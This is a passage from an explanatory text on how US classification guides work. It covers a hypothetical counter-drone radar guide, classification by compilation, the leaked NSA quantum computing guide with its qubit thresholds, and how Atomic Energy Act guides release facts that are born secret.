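| Rate of rainfall at which Lantern stops detecting small drones | Secret | 1.4(g) | 1 March 2036 | | Covers estimates and results from single tests |

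The rainfall line also needs three statements. The damage statement might be "An adversary could time a drone attack for rain heavy enough to blind the radar", and the unclassified statement might be "Rain shortens Lantern's range."

The engineer and the analyst now both find the line about a rate of rainfall and mark the sentence Secret until 2036. They also agree that the sentence "Lantern's range is shorter in rain" is unclassified. Under the old line, the engineer might well have marked that Secret too. The manual requires tables to include what is not classified because, if a guide lists only secrets, a careful reader who finds one about rain will tend to treat everything about rain as secret.

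Even when the guide lists a fact as unclassified, the analyst has to send the slide through the department's public release review, which may withhold it for other reasons. The unclassified statement listed under a secret also helps the reviewer, because the official has already judged its wording safe.

Splitting a subject into several lines creates a risk that they overlap. NASA's handbook divides security weaknesses into four sample lines. Weak points in a perimeter are Confidential for two years, or until the day after someone fixes them. Weak points around an area where classified material is stored in the open are Secret for up to ten years, and a separate line makes permanent ones Secret for the full ten. General information about weaknesses in ordinary work areas is "Sensitive But Unclassified", a label that predates CUI. The scheme is mostly sensible, but a hole in the fence around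 an open storage area fits both the Confidential line and a Secret one. Adding "other than open storage areas" to the Confidential line would remove the overlap.

### Facts that are secret only together

Two harmless facts can together reveal a secret. Suppose a press release mentions that the army tested Lantern at a certain base on 14 May, and a conference talk mentions that rain made the radar lose its targets in that test. Neither gives a figure for the radar's performance, but anyone can look up how hard it rained at the base that day and learn a rate of rainfall at which the radar fails.

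Classifying such a combination is called classification by compilation. The manual requires the official to describe it in the guide as specifically as any other entry, including its classification level and duration.

| Element of information | Level | Reason | Declassify on | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date and place of a rain test, together with the fact that Lantern lost drones during it | Secret | 1.4(g) | 1 March 2036 | Either fact alone is unclassified. Public weather records supply the rate of rainfall. |

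Without the remark, a user who sees the date of a test may assume that test dates are secret. Several Secret facts can also become Top Secret when compiled. Before writing the entry, the official should check whether another official has already classified the same combination.

The manual directs officials to avoid classifying data merely because there is a lot of it in one place, unless they can explain the damage. The combination has to reveal something that the separate items do not. A folder of 400 unclassified Lantern maintenance reports isn't secret because of its size, even if it would be useful to a rival. But if the reports together showed that every set fails after about 900 hours, the official could classify that finding and any collection complete enough to reveal it. The entry should then describe the failure rate, so that a user can tell that a dozen reports about flat tyres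 on the radar's trailer are still unclassified.

Without this limit, almost any program could classify its whole archive. The limit is hard to apply because the official has to foresee what a patient outsider could work out from a large collection. A drafter can at least ask someone outside the program to see what they can infer from it.

### Guides that overlap

Even a well-written guide can contradict another one, so officials must search an index of existing guides before they start drafting. The Defense Technical Information Center (DTIC), the department's library of technical reports, keeps one version of the index on the department's unclassified network and another on its Secret network. DTIC keeps no Top Secret guides, but the issuing office must file a form even for a guide too sensitive to deposit, so the index should at least show that the guide exists. The drafter must also consult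 the office for special access programs, which have tighter access rules than their classification level alone requires. That office may know of a conflict that the drafter isn't cleared to hear about.

Suppose the navy buys a version of Lantern for its ships, and the navy's guide marks the range Confidential. The manual requires both officials to know about the difference and both guides to address it accurately, but it doesn't require them to agree. The difference may have a good reason, for instance if the ship's other sensors would spot the drone anyway. If it doesn't, an engineer who works on both versions will have to mark the same number at two levels.

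When the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency reviewed its classification guides, it found 65 in use. According to Defense One (2023), some of the instructions were "conflicting, vague, or subjective", and the agency's leaders concluded that the guides made it nearly impossible for staff to classify anything properly. *The Consolidated NGA (CoNGA) Security Classification Guide (SCG)*, a 2017 agency briefing, describes how more than 30 people merged the guides into one, spending over 2,000 hours in five months on top of their usual jobs. They cut more than 3,000 lines to 558 and stopped using the Confidential level. Each official kept authority over particular lines of the merged guide.

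The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (2017) reported to ISOO that it had merged 37 guides into one, while another 29, for compartmented or special access programs, remained separate. The agency lowered the classification of only 45 lines, so the consolidation removed repetition more than it reduced secrecy.

Congress has pushed for something similar for unidentified aerial phenomena (UAP), the government's term for UFOs. According to MeriTalk, the fiscal year 2026 defense policy act requires the Pentagon office that investigates them to account for every guide that governs UAP reports. The office's director may then issue a single classification matrix for the programs involved. One supporter told DefenseScoop (2025) that the requirement to account for the guides answered long-standing concerns about overclassification.

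When several defense organisations share a program from the start, they can avoid the problem with a core guide. An official with authority over all of them signs this guide, which covers the facts they have in common. Each organisation then writes an annex for its own facts. For Lantern, the core guide would set the classification of the range and the rain filter once, and the navy's annex would cover how the radar behaves on a moving ship. This is harder to do if the Department of Homeland Security buys Lantern to protect airports, because no defense official has authority over both departments. The departments would need a joint guide or two guides that they keep consistent.

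Sometimes an official can't wait for a guide to go through this process. If a soldier discovers that a strip of cheap foil hides a drone from Lantern, the army needs a decision within days, before the discovery spreads through unmarked emails. The official can issue a signed memorandum in the same table format as a guide, but must still coordinate it with other organisations and send a copy to DTIC. The official must also move the decision into a guide within a year. Otherwise the army's rules on Lantern would be scattered across the guide and separate memoranda, and a new employee who received only the guide wouldn't learn that the foil is secret.

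### A real guide against the rules

The U.S. Air Force's *Global Broadcast Service Security Classification/Declassification Guide (SCG)* (2007), which covers a satellite system that sends video and imagery to troops, shows how these rules compare with practice. It is unusual because the Air Force approved it for public release. It predates the current executive order and the 2025 manual, so its departures from the present rules weren't necessarily violations at the time. They would still cause difficulties for the users of any guide.

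The entries on unplanned outages are good. The first notice that a transmitting site has stopped broadcasting is unclassified but for official use only. Discussions about how to fix the outage are Confidential. Its projected length is Secret because, as the remarks explain, an adversary who knew it could plan for the outage. Someone writing about an outage only has to know which of these the message contains.

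The guide also usefully lists what is unclassified: the system's mission and architecture, the amount of data it has sent in the past, and the fact that it has a vulnerability. Including that last fact prevents needless secrecy, because nearly every system has vulnerabilities and only the details of them are secret.

Four other lines contain ranges. The link between an information source and the system is listed as "TS through U", depending on the source's own guide, but the entry doesn't name any guide to consult. Ways to deny service to many users are classified from Secret to Top Secret, and ways to deny it to a few from CUI to Secret. For both, whoever discovers the problem is supposed to choose a level using "best judgment", and to protect the information at the top of the range until someone settles the level. Results of security tests also range from CUI to Secret, and the organisation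 that ran the test decides which level applies.

The Air Force had a reasonable excuse for these ranges, since nobody can describe a weakness before finding it. But the drafter could have described its effects, with one line for methods that silence every receiver a transmitting site serves and another for methods that silence a single receiver. This would have been a small change, because the remarks already make roughly this distinction. As written, the guide requires a technician with no original classification authority to choose between Secret and Top Secret.

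Many lines also keep information classified until the "end of service life" of a transmitting site. These lines have a code that exempts them from the 25-year limit, but no latest date. Under the 2025 manual, the drafter would have to add one, because equipment tends to stay in service longer than expected. The guide also has a general warning that unclassified items may become classified when compiled, but it gives no examples, so a user can't tell which combinations to watch for.

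The Navy's guide on unidentified aerial phenomena, partly released under the Freedom of Information Act with most of its table withheld (U.S. Navy, 2021), has a different problem. Its general instructions tell users to apply the highest level given in either this guide or the guide for the source or method that produced the information. So a fact that this guide marks Secret "may well be" Top Secret because of the sensor that recorded it. The Navy had a real secret to protect, since the camera may be sensitive even when the blurry object it filmed is uninteresting. But the instruction works much like "at a minimum", because a user who can't see the camera's guide can't be sure of the level.

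A precise manual does not guarantee that guides will be precise or that the department will follow its own general advice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Manual Urges Precision in Classifying Information* made this point about the 2013 edition. The manual advised against classifying intelligence budgets in general, but the department kept the budget total of each of its intelligence agencies secret. The 2025 edition gives the same advice.

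### Keeping the guides themselves from the public

The Global Broadcast Service guide is rare in being public. Many guides are classified, and the manual does not authorise the public release of unclassified ones. Officials may protect an unclassified guide as controlled unclassified information (CUI) because its contents, taken together, could point to critical information. The public gets summaries instead, such as the Department of Defense's *FY 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review (FCGR)* (2022). This public report, which has a classified annex, covers the review of guides that agencies carry out every five years.

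The best argument for withholding guides is that they would help spies choose what to target. A spy with the Lantern guide would know which facts the army thinks matter most. The wording of an entry can also reveal a secret. A rival who read "Flight patterns that the software mistakes for birds" would learn that such patterns exist, and could search for them with a few drones and some patience.

When a guide's entries are secret, outsiders can't judge whether they are reasonable. A university researcher can't learn that a planned paper comes close to something the army wants to protect, and a journalist who suspects that an official has classified an embarrassment can't check the stated reason. John Greenewald, who obtained the Navy's guide, complained in December 2024 on The Black Vault's *Unidentified Aerial Phenomenon (UAP) Security Classification Guide, ID#04-030, Naval Intelligence Activity*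 page that the guide was creating "huge roadblocks" for information requests and that the Navy had never updated it. The second complaint was slightly premature, because the five-year review wasn't due until April 2025. The first is harder for outsiders to assess, because the Navy withheld the lines that would show whether its refusals were justified.

The legal ground for withholding unclassified guides has also weakened. The cover of the U.S. Air Force's *AGM-86B Air Launched Cruise Missile (ALCM) Security Classification Guide* (1997) cites a Freedom of Information Act exemption for agencies' internal rules and practices. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court limited that exemption to personnel matters. Marking a guide as controlled unclassified information (CUI) isn't sufficient ground for withholding it either, so an agency now needs another exemption that applies.

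The argument about targets is strong for some lines and weak for others. A rival learns almost nothing from reading that Lantern's maximum range is secret, since armies usually hide that figure for any radar, but it could learn more from the line about flight patterns. The army could withhold that line and publish the range line, the unclassified lines and most of the open wording. Researchers and reporters would then know a good part of the boundary between secret and unclassified facts. Splitting a guide this way is practical. In 2017 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency planned a Secret version of its consolidated guide and a wholly unclassified one, although it intended the unclassified version for DTIC and not for the public.

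## How the NSA divided open from secret quantum computing research

A leak has made one highly classified guide public almost in full. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's communications. Its *Classification Guide for NSA/CSS Quantum Computing Research* (NSA, 2011) took effect on 21 September 2011 as guide 10-25. The Washington Post published it on 2 January 2014 from documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden had supplied. The newspaper left out the name of the official who approved the guide.

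The NSA cared about quantum computing because a large enough quantum computer could factor the huge numbers that protect much of the internet's encrypted traffic. But most of the science came from university laboratories that publish their results. The NSA had to separate open from secret research across a whole field, while the official behind the Lantern guide only had to sort facts about a radar that the army was buying.

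A qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, while an ordinary bit is always one or the other. A physical qubit is the object that holds this state, such as an atom or a small superconducting circuit, and stray disturbances easily spoil the state. A logical qubit is a group of physical qubits arranged so that the machine can detect and correct their errors.

### What the agency wanted to hide

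The NSA had a selfish reason to leave basic research open, because it considered the open programs it funded the major source of new ideas in the field, and they trained the people it would later want to hire. It also wanted to be able to break other countries' codes with a quantum computer one day, and to protect American systems against such attacks.

The guide therefore leaves "basic-level, academic-scale research" unclassified and gives two grounds for classifying more comprehensive work. The work might disclose techniques that secrecy could still protect, or it might imply, "rightly or wrongly, serious intent" to develop a code-breaking machine on a large scale. On the second ground, an official could classify a project that contained no valuable technique, because a rival who heard of it would conclude that the Americans were serious about building such a machine.

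The guide covers only research and early planning. If the agency had gone on to build a large machine, that program would have needed its own guide.

### Three numerical thresholds

The agency called its unclassified research Level A and its classified research Level B. A project reached Level B if it passed any one of three thresholds.

| Type of work | Level B starts at | Condition |
|---|---|---|
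| Detailed engineering design | 51 physical qubits | Detailed enough for industrial fabrication |
| Building and operating a device | 21 physical qubits | Operations accurate enough, or nearly so, for efficient error correction |
| Building and operating logical qubits | 3 logical qubits | Fast and precise enough to preserve information and run operations between the qubits |

The thresholds applied only to research that the NSA conducted or sponsored. A company that built a 60-qubit chip with its own money broke no rule, because the government cannot classify information it does not own or control.

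All of these numbers are far below what code-breaking requires. A paper cited in *Logical quantum processor based on reconfigurable atom arrays* (Bluvstein, Evered and colleagues, 2023) estimated that breaking a standard encryption key would take 20 million imperfect qubits. Later estimates are much lower but still far above 51. The thresholds make more sense as a measure of how far a project had moved beyond ordinary academic work. Physicists at the University of Innsbruck had entangled 14 qubits in 2010, according to *NSA keys into quantum computing* (Cartwright, 2014). An accurate 21-qubit device would have had 50% more qubits, so the threshold was a little beyond what a leading university could do.

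The guide doesn't explain why the agency chose 21. One possible reason is that a common error-correcting code uses seven physical qubits for each logical qubit, so three logical qubits would need 21.

Numbers are easier to apply consistently than words like "advanced" or "significant", because two program managers counting qubits will usually get the same answer. The definitions also require accurate operations, so a device with 100 unreliable qubits doesn't pass the 21-qubit threshold. MITRE (2025) describes a measure called quantum volume that handles the same problem with a single number, the smaller of the qubit count and the number of consecutive operations the qubits can perform. A 1,000-qubit machine that fails after ten operations scores ten on that measure.

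The disadvantage of a qubit limit is that the count only approximates how much a project would help a rival. Adding the 21st qubit reveals no more than adding the 20th did, yet it makes the whole project secret. A clever method of controlling five qubits might help a rival more than an ordinary device with 25. The guide partly allows for this, since a project could also be secret because of its purpose. According to *NSA seeks to build quantum computer* (Rich and Gellman, 2014), the agency expected to have full control of just two semiconductor qubits by the end of September 2013, but much of the program that included them ran under classified contracts.

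### How the entries hide intent

Most of the guide's 30 entries concern what the agency was doing and thinking, not how its devices worked. The table paraphrases some of the most telling. "For official use only" is an older label for unclassified information with restricted handling.

| Fact | Classification |
|---|---|
| The NSA funds quantum computing research by unnamed outsiders | Unclassified |
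| The NSA does some classified research on quantum computing | Unclassified, for official use only |
| A specific classified project exists | Secret at a minimum |
| The NSA has determined that quantum computing is, or is not, useful for its work on codes | Secret at a minimum |
| A plan to build a code-breaking quantum computer exists, or does not exist | Top Secret at a minimum |
| The NSA has changed its estimate of when or how such a machine could be built, because of an open breakthrough | Unclassified, for official use only, at a minimum |
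| The NSA has changed that estimate because of a classified breakthrough | Secret at a minimum (details: Top Secret) |

The agency could hardly have hidden its general interest. Cartwright reports that in 2006 it announced a joint institute for quantum research with the University of Maryland and the government's standards laboratory. When the leak came, Raymond Laflamme, a quantum information theorist at the University of Waterloo, rated his surprise at zero out of ten. But rivals couldn't learn by guessing whether the agency had a definite plan.

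The entry on the plan covers its absence as well as its existence because, if officials could freely say "we have no such plan" in years when that was true, their first refusal to comment would reveal that a plan existed. The entry on usefulness also covers a lack of usefulness, and its remark gives the example of a decision to fund or not to fund a specific classified project. A decision not to fund one can reveal to a rival that an approach is a dead end.

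The two entries on changed estimates apply this reasoning to the agency's opinions. Suppose a university publishes a way to halve the error rate of a certain kind of qubit, and the NSA concludes that a code-breaking machine is five years closer. Rival experts can read the same paper and reach the same conclusion, so revealing that the agency has changed its estimate tells them little. The NSA would still normally classify its analysis of the paper. But if the improvement came from a secret laboratory, a rival would see no public reason for the more optimistic estimate and would suspect a hidden success, so the NSA classified the change itself.

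The distinction is clever, but it depends on tracing each change in an estimate to one cause. An estimate may change because of three open papers and one classified experiment together. The guide has no entry for that case, and a careful employee would choose Secret.

The agency's involvement in developing special materials for unclassified quantum computing was unclassified, provided it didn't involve developing special production facilities. Using such a facility to make materials for a code-breaking machine was Secret because, according to the remarks, a plant indicates a commitment beyond unclassified research. A rival could learn of that commitment from a construction contract without knowing any physics.

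Other entries depend on what the public already knows. The agency could openly confirm that a quantum computer would break RSA, a widely used encryption method, because everyone in the field knew it. An agency finding that another design was weak was at least Secret if the weakness was not widely known. The fact that a specific government system was vulnerable was Top Secret, but the fact that the NSA was trying to design replacements was unclassified.

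### A line that outsiders could not see

The NSA classified both the thresholds and their existence as Secret. Outsiders could learn that the agency did "Level A" and "Level B" research, but not that the number of qubits separated the two.

Suppose a university group with NSA funding and an accurate 18-qubit device wants to add four qubits. Its members have no clearances, so nobody can tell them that a 22-qubit device would exceed the classification threshold. The agency's program manager can refuse to pay for the larger device, or move the work to a cleared laboratory, but can't explain why. If the group finds the money for the extra qubits in its existing grant, it may present Level B results at a conference before the manager hears about them. Grantees are supposed to protect anything that seems to need classification, but this group has no reason to think a 22-qubit device does.

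The agency could have put a limit of 20 qubits in the grant without giving a reason. That would work for one grant, but once several groups compared their contracts, they would know the number.

One argument for hiding the thresholds is that a rival who knew them could look for secret successors to open projects that stopped just short of 21 qubits, and would learn what the NSA regarded as serious work. But a rival could have made a fair guess from the published record of 14 qubits, and the researchers who most needed to know the thresholds couldn't be told. Hiding the existence of a plan protected much more than hiding the numbers did. Even after a newspaper published the thresholds in January 2014, cleared employees still had to treat them as Secret, because a leak doesn't declassify anything.

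Employees who could see the guide had a different problem, because 14 of its 30 entries (A.7 to A.14, C.1 to C.3, C.5, D.1 and F.4) give a level "at a minimum", wording that the Department of Defense manual now bans. This does little harm in the Top Secret entries, since there is no higher level and the remarks only concern possible extra limits on access. It matters more in entries such as the one on non-technical details of classified research, including schedules, which is "Confidential at a minimum".

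The worst cases are three entries that classify new quantum algorithms from unclassified research as "Unclassified at a minimum", which, taken literally, permits any level. According to the remarks, the agency may protect an improvement "on a case-by-case basis", and users should ask the guide's contact. One example is a fast method for deciding whether two networks have the same structure, a famous problem in computer science. A mathematician with an open grant could solve it and only then learn that the government considered the answer secret.

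The entries could have described algorithms by their effects, as the Air Force's satellite guide did with undiscovered weaknesses, instead of by how much faster they run. One entry could have classified algorithms that weaken an encryption method in use, and another could have left the rest unclassified.

### When open research passed the thresholds

According to the guide's remarks, the agency expected the values to change "based on achievements in the open community". This was sensible, but the guide needed regular review, because open research passed all three of the 2011 thresholds within about twelve years.

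| Date | Open work | Size | 2011 thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Trapped ions at Innsbruck | 14 physical qubits | None |
| 2019 | Google's Sycamore processor | 53 physical qubits | 21-qubit device and, by implication, 51-qubit design |
| December 2023 | Atom array at Harvard | Up to 280 physical qubits, with 4 logical qubits entangled | All three |
| November 2025 | Quantinuum's Helios | 98 physical qubits | Both physical-qubit thresholds |
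| July 2026 | Superconducting processor running logical operations | 107 physical qubits | Both physical-qubit thresholds |

Open research had probably passed the 21-qubit threshold by 2019. Sycamore's operations were nearly accurate enough for error correction, and Google released the circuits it had run, which *Classical Sampling of Random Quantum Circuits with Bounded Fidelity* (2021) used to test a method for imitating the experiment on ordinary computers. An official could have argued for an earlier date on the basis of a 51-atom quantum simulator from 2017, which *Programmable few-atom Bragg scattering and ground-state cooling in a cavity* (2025) cites. But an official could also have argued that it didn't count, because a simulator of that kind lets all its atoms interact together instead of running a chosen sequence of operations on particular qubits.

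The design threshold is harder to date. Google couldn't have made a 53-qubit chip without a design detailed enough to manufacture, so someone outside government had passed the threshold by 2019. Such a design may still have been unpublished, since companies keep their fabrication drawings private, and a rival government might still have valued a copy.

The logical-qubit threshold lasted longest, and its definition matters most. Bluvstein and colleagues reported in December 2023 that they had entangled four logical qubits, each made of seven atoms, when earlier experiments had reached two. Their code can correct any error in a single atom, as the NSA's definition requires. The entangled state matched the ideal one with 72 percent fidelity, or 99.85 percent when they discarded every run in which their checks found a fault. They didn't repeat the correction during the computation, so a strict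 official might have said that the device didn't yet preserve information well enough.

The same paper became better known for a calculation with 48 logical qubits, but those don't meet the NSA's definition. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) explains that the code behind them detects errors so that the experimenters can discard the bad runs, but doesn't actively correct them. In July 2026, Martiel, Chung and colleagues encoded a 64-qubit computation in 76 physical qubits (*Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*). They also only detected errors, and kept about one run in 2,600. Neither experiment had any logical qubits under the guide's definition, so an official who relied on headlines would have counted 48 or 64 too many.

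Later work shows more clearly how far the field has come. Quantinuum has teleported a logical qubit while correcting errors in real time, using up to 30 physical qubits. Its 98-qubit Helios machine, described in *Helios* (2025), has since run the calculations in *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even* (2026). Helios and an older 56-qubit machine also ran the tests in *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026). *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) reports several basic logical operations on 107 qubits. In November 2026, Hughes reported a failure rate of 0.0005 percent on Helios in *A new record in quantum error correction*.

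If the 2011 values still applied, an NSA-funded academic who built a device a quarter the size of Helios would be doing classified research. Raising the values would fix this for new work but not for old documents. Under the guide, information stays secret for 25 years after the original decision or the creation of each document, whichever is later. An NSA report written in 2018 about a 25-qubit device could therefore stay secret until 2043, unless somebody reviewed it sooner. AI thresholds based on computing power would become outdated in the same way.

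The government's own spending can also move a line that follows open research. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds speculative research for the intelligence agencies, says it has paid for quantum computing research since 2009. A notice in SAM Daily (2023) invited researchers to join a four-year program to entangle two error-corrected logical qubits. ExecutiveGov lists Harvard among the four institutions that won contracts. The program's goal is one qubit short of the NSA's threshold, but two is the obvious next step after one, and no public evidence connects the goal to the threshold.

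### What later versions might say

The published guide's change register is blank, and no later version is public. The NSA should have reviewed the guide several times by now, since reviews are due every five years, but outsiders can't tell whether it raised the numerical thresholds, replaced them with a measure like quantum volume, or dropped them. They also can't tell whether the thresholds ever caused a real project to move from a university to a secret laboratory.

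The government's recent openness offers only weak clues about what is classified. In June 2026 the White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026) ordered a national effort to build a quantum computer large enough for scientific discovery, with a public summary of its specifications "as appropriate". The order requires officials to consult the NSA's director about improving the effort and calls for security controls that don't unduly hold back innovation, but it doesn't specify what is classified. Eight days later, the NSA laboratory that had issued the 2011 guide announced a program to speed up American quantum computing (Ligon, 2026, *NSA, DEVCOM Army Research Office Launch QuantumEAGLe Initiative*).

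Both announcements are compatible with the 2011 entry on plans. That entry keeps secret whether there is a plan to build a code-breaking machine, and neither announcement mentions such a plan. But a sufficiently large general-purpose machine could break codes whatever its builders intended, so building one now reveals less about intent than it would have in 2011.

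## How nuclear guides open facts that a statute makes secret

Under the executive order, a new fact is unclassified until an official classifies it. But under the Atomic Energy Act, any fact about nuclear technology that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment somebody discovers it until the Department of Energy releases it. People in the field call such facts "born classified" or "born secret". So while the rows marked Secret matter most in the Lantern guide, because they create secrets, the unclassified rows matter at least as much in a nuclear guide, because they open facts that would otherwise stay secret.

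Restricted Data covers three subjects: the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons; the production of special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition begins with "all data". Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, stresses in *About the blog*, a page on his blog Restricted Data, that Congress did not limit the definition to data created by the government or data that an official considers dangerous. Taken literally, the definition covers a student's calculation at home and the workings of an ordinary power station.

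| Question | Executive order | Atomic Energy Act |
|---|---|---|
| What is the status of a new fact that nobody has reviewed? | Unclassified | Secret, if it fits the definition |
| Who makes the first decision about it? | Any official with original classification authority | One director at the Department of Energy |
| When does the secrecy end? | On a date or event, normally within 25 years | When the department declassifies the fact |
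| Does it reach facts that private people discover with their own money? | No | Yes |
| Who can change the basic rule? | The President | Congress |

The fourth row has the odd consequence that someone without a clearance could make a discovery and then have no right to possess it. In *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, another chapter of his treatise, Quist explains that the Act doesn't forbid anyone to generate Restricted Data, only to pass it to people who aren't authorised to have it. According to *Liminal 1946* (2013), on the blog Restricted Data, the House of Representatives raised the penalty for misuse or espionage to death or life imprisonment, and this stayed in the final 1946 bill.

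### The first release rules

The Manhattan Project was secret as a whole, so its leaders didn't have to think hard about which individual facts to keep secret until they wanted to tell the public something. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, commissioned the physicist Henry Smyth to write an official history, and the War Department released it within days of the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945. Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to Groves, wrote rules that grouped the conditions for including information in the history into three pairs.

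1. The fact was important for understanding the project as a whole, or was of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
2. Competent scientists generally knew it already, or could work it out from what they knew and the news that the project had succeeded.
3. It had no real bearing on making bombs, or a small group could discover it within a year in a college laboratory. (This is the fifteen-scientist test.)

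Quist writes that a fact had to meet at least one condition in every pair. But the text he reproduces has "or" between the second and third pairs, which would let through a fact that satisfied only one of those two pairs. Under that reading, Smyth could print something that no outsider knew or could guess, provided it had no bearing on making bombs. In any case, Groves's staff left out how to build the bomb itself.

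The army hoped that publishing some facts would make it easier to protect the rest, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, an account by the Energy Department's technical information office (OSTI). In the foreword to the Smyth Report, Groves wrote that "no requests for additional information should be made" and warned that anyone who disclosed more could be punished under the Espionage Act. Wellerstein, quoted in Secrecy News (2021), concludes that "disclosure could be a form of control as well."

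The history satisfied neither the scientists, who wanted freedom to publish, nor the contractors, who wanted the army to release reports on their wartime work. In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to draft a policy. Tolman's committee of eminent scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, sorted the project's topics into three groups: release now, consider for release, and keep secret. They listed eight reasons for releasing a fact, such as that it would help science progress or that a minor experiment could reveal it, and only three for withholding it: harm to military security, to the American position in international talks, or to patents. The members doubted that concealing science could help national security for long. They thought close control might be justified if war was likely within five or ten years, but that it would weaken the country disastrously over twenty.

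President Truman approved the policy, and the first declassification guides followed at the end of March 1946. The army refused to release any fact that the guides did not specifically list as unclassified. Several scientists objected that the guides were supposed to be broad and leave the details to expert reviewers. The scientists largely won, and the reviewers' judgment became an essential part of the process. Even so, the reviewers declassified only about 500 documents by the end of the year.

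In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress made secrecy the legal default for nuclear data. The new Atomic Energy Commission could release data only if publication would not "adversely affect" the common defense and security. This test was hard to meet because almost any technical fact might help a rival a little. The 1954 Act, which is still in force, instead allows release if publication would not create "undue risk", so the government can accept a small risk for a good reason.

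The commission also began to open whole fields at once. In 1948 it issued a guide to areas of research that were unlikely to produce secrets, and let laboratory directors release reports in those areas without sending each one to headquarters. More than half of the technical papers its laboratories published in 1949 were released this way. The department estimated that it had released all of its basic science by 1953, all information about civilian nuclear power by 1959, and about half of the information about nuclear weapon technology by 1993.

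### How the Department of Energy decides now

The Department of Energy runs the system under Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*. The director of its Office of Classification determines whether new information is Restricted Data, sets its level and issues the guides. Another agency that wants to include Restricted Data topics in its own guide must send the draft to the director before issuing it. A different official, the director of the Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security, decides what to declassify, and users learn of these decisions through the guides.

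The Energy and Defense departments can jointly move facts that mainly concern the military use of nuclear weapons, such as where the weapons are deployed, into a category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this information is still classified, but the military can protect it much like other secrets. Both departments must agree to declassify it, and under the Atomic Energy Act the President decides if they can't agree.

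To decide whether a fact should be secret, the officials consider seven questions.

- Is it so widely known or obvious that classifying it would make the whole system look foolish?
- Would publication help someone develop countermeasures or otherwise endanger an American weapon?
- Would it significantly help a potential adversary to acquire or improve nuclear weapons, or make material for them?
- Would it help terrorists?
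- Would it harm foreign relations?
- Would it benefit the public, through debate, education or economic growth?
- Would it help a government program by cutting costs or winning public acceptance?

The last two are about the benefits of openness. The executive order doesn't require officials to weigh these benefits when they classify a fact, so the nuclear system has the more balanced test for release, even though it makes facts secret by default. The director must also leave a fact unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Quist, writing about an earlier version of the rule, questioned whether the Act allows this. If the Act itself makes the data secret, a director's doubt may not be enough to open it.

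The rule then lists six kinds of information that officials should presume to be Restricted Data, including detailed weapon designs, weapons' vulnerabilities to sabotage, and the critical steps in producing nuclear material. Fourteen other kinds are presumed unclassified, including basic science, civilian power reactors (but not uranium enrichment), and anything solely about health, safety or the environment. Some presumptions separate a general fact from its details, as the Lantern guide does with "beyond five kilometres". For example, the department can normally state that a nuclear test had a yield of 20 to 150 kilotons, but specific weapon yields are presumed secret.

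A nuclear guide gives each classified topic a level and a category. Restricted Data has no declassification date, so documents that contain it never become public automatically. Instead, the department must review its guides at least every five years and ask whether each topic still meets the criteria. If it doesn't do this review properly, the information stays secret.

The people who apply the guides also have less freedom than the Lantern engineer. They need special training, renewed every two years, and may classify only in subjects they know. Most also need a written designation, but the Defense Department's own staff do not. They must work from a guide, a bulletin or an older document that marks each portion separately. They may raise a document's level on the basis of an older document, so a mistake in the older one can spread secrecy. They may lower a level only on the basis of a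 guide.

The two systems differ most clearly when the guide has no matching row. The Lantern engineer has to guess or send the question to someone with classification authority. A nuclear classifier must protect the document as at least Secret and refer it upward. The director then has 30 days to point to existing guidance, or 90 days to rule on a new fact. If a paper might contain Restricted Data, only an authorised reviewer, usually at the Energy Department, can clear it for publication, even if a classifier is certain that it contains nothing secret.

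Outsiders can't normally see the guides, but they can see some of the decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002* (2009) describes RDD-8, a 169-page list of facts that the Department of Energy and its predecessors had declassified. The department marked the list "Official Use Only" and released it only after the federation filed a Freedom of Information Act request. The list serves as a history, and its previous edition, the department's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946 to the Present* (2001), tells readers to use guides instead when they classify documents. Later decisions collected by the federation show how narrow a release can be. One from January 2004 declassified the use of "optical pumping" in a laser process for separating plutonium.

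The rule, Part 1045, is much easier to change than the Act. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set Part 1045 to expire after five years unless the department extended it. The department withdrew that measure on 9 July after objections, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), but a companion proposal could still have the same effect. If Part 1045 lapsed, the Act would still keep nuclear data secret, but much of what softens the Act would disappear, such as the list of presumptively open subjects and the rule about doubt.

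### Laser fusion: opening a field after others have

In inertial confinement fusion, powerful lasers compress a tiny target of fuel until its atoms fuse. It might one day produce electricity, but some of the physics is relevant to nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain declassified research on controlled fusion in August 1957, before anyone had built a laser, but much of the later work on laser fusion was secret.

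Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California had the most powerful laser in the field, but for years they could describe their progress only in general terms. In December 1993, the Department of Energy decided to declassify parts of the laser fusion program. According to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy Is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994), the department noted in its announcement that researchers in other countries were already publishing their own work. Researchers in Japan and Germany could now see Livermore's results in more detail.

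By then, secrecy about the facts that foreigners had published protected little, and it kept American scientists out of their rivals' public discussion. An official classifying under the executive order could have made the same mistake, but would at least have had to choose an end date. The 1954 Act requires the government to review Restricted Data continuously, but it sets no date for reconsidering any particular fact.

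The department has continued to declassify the field piece by piece. *Declassification Determination*, a later form in Moury's name, releases "all output results" from Livermore's target simulation code for unclassified targets, "other than data classified by other topics." Releasing the results as a class spares reviewers from ruling on each calculation. But a physicist can't apply the exception without knowing the other topics, so the rule is useful only to someone with access to the rest of the guidance.

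### SILEX: a private invention becomes secret

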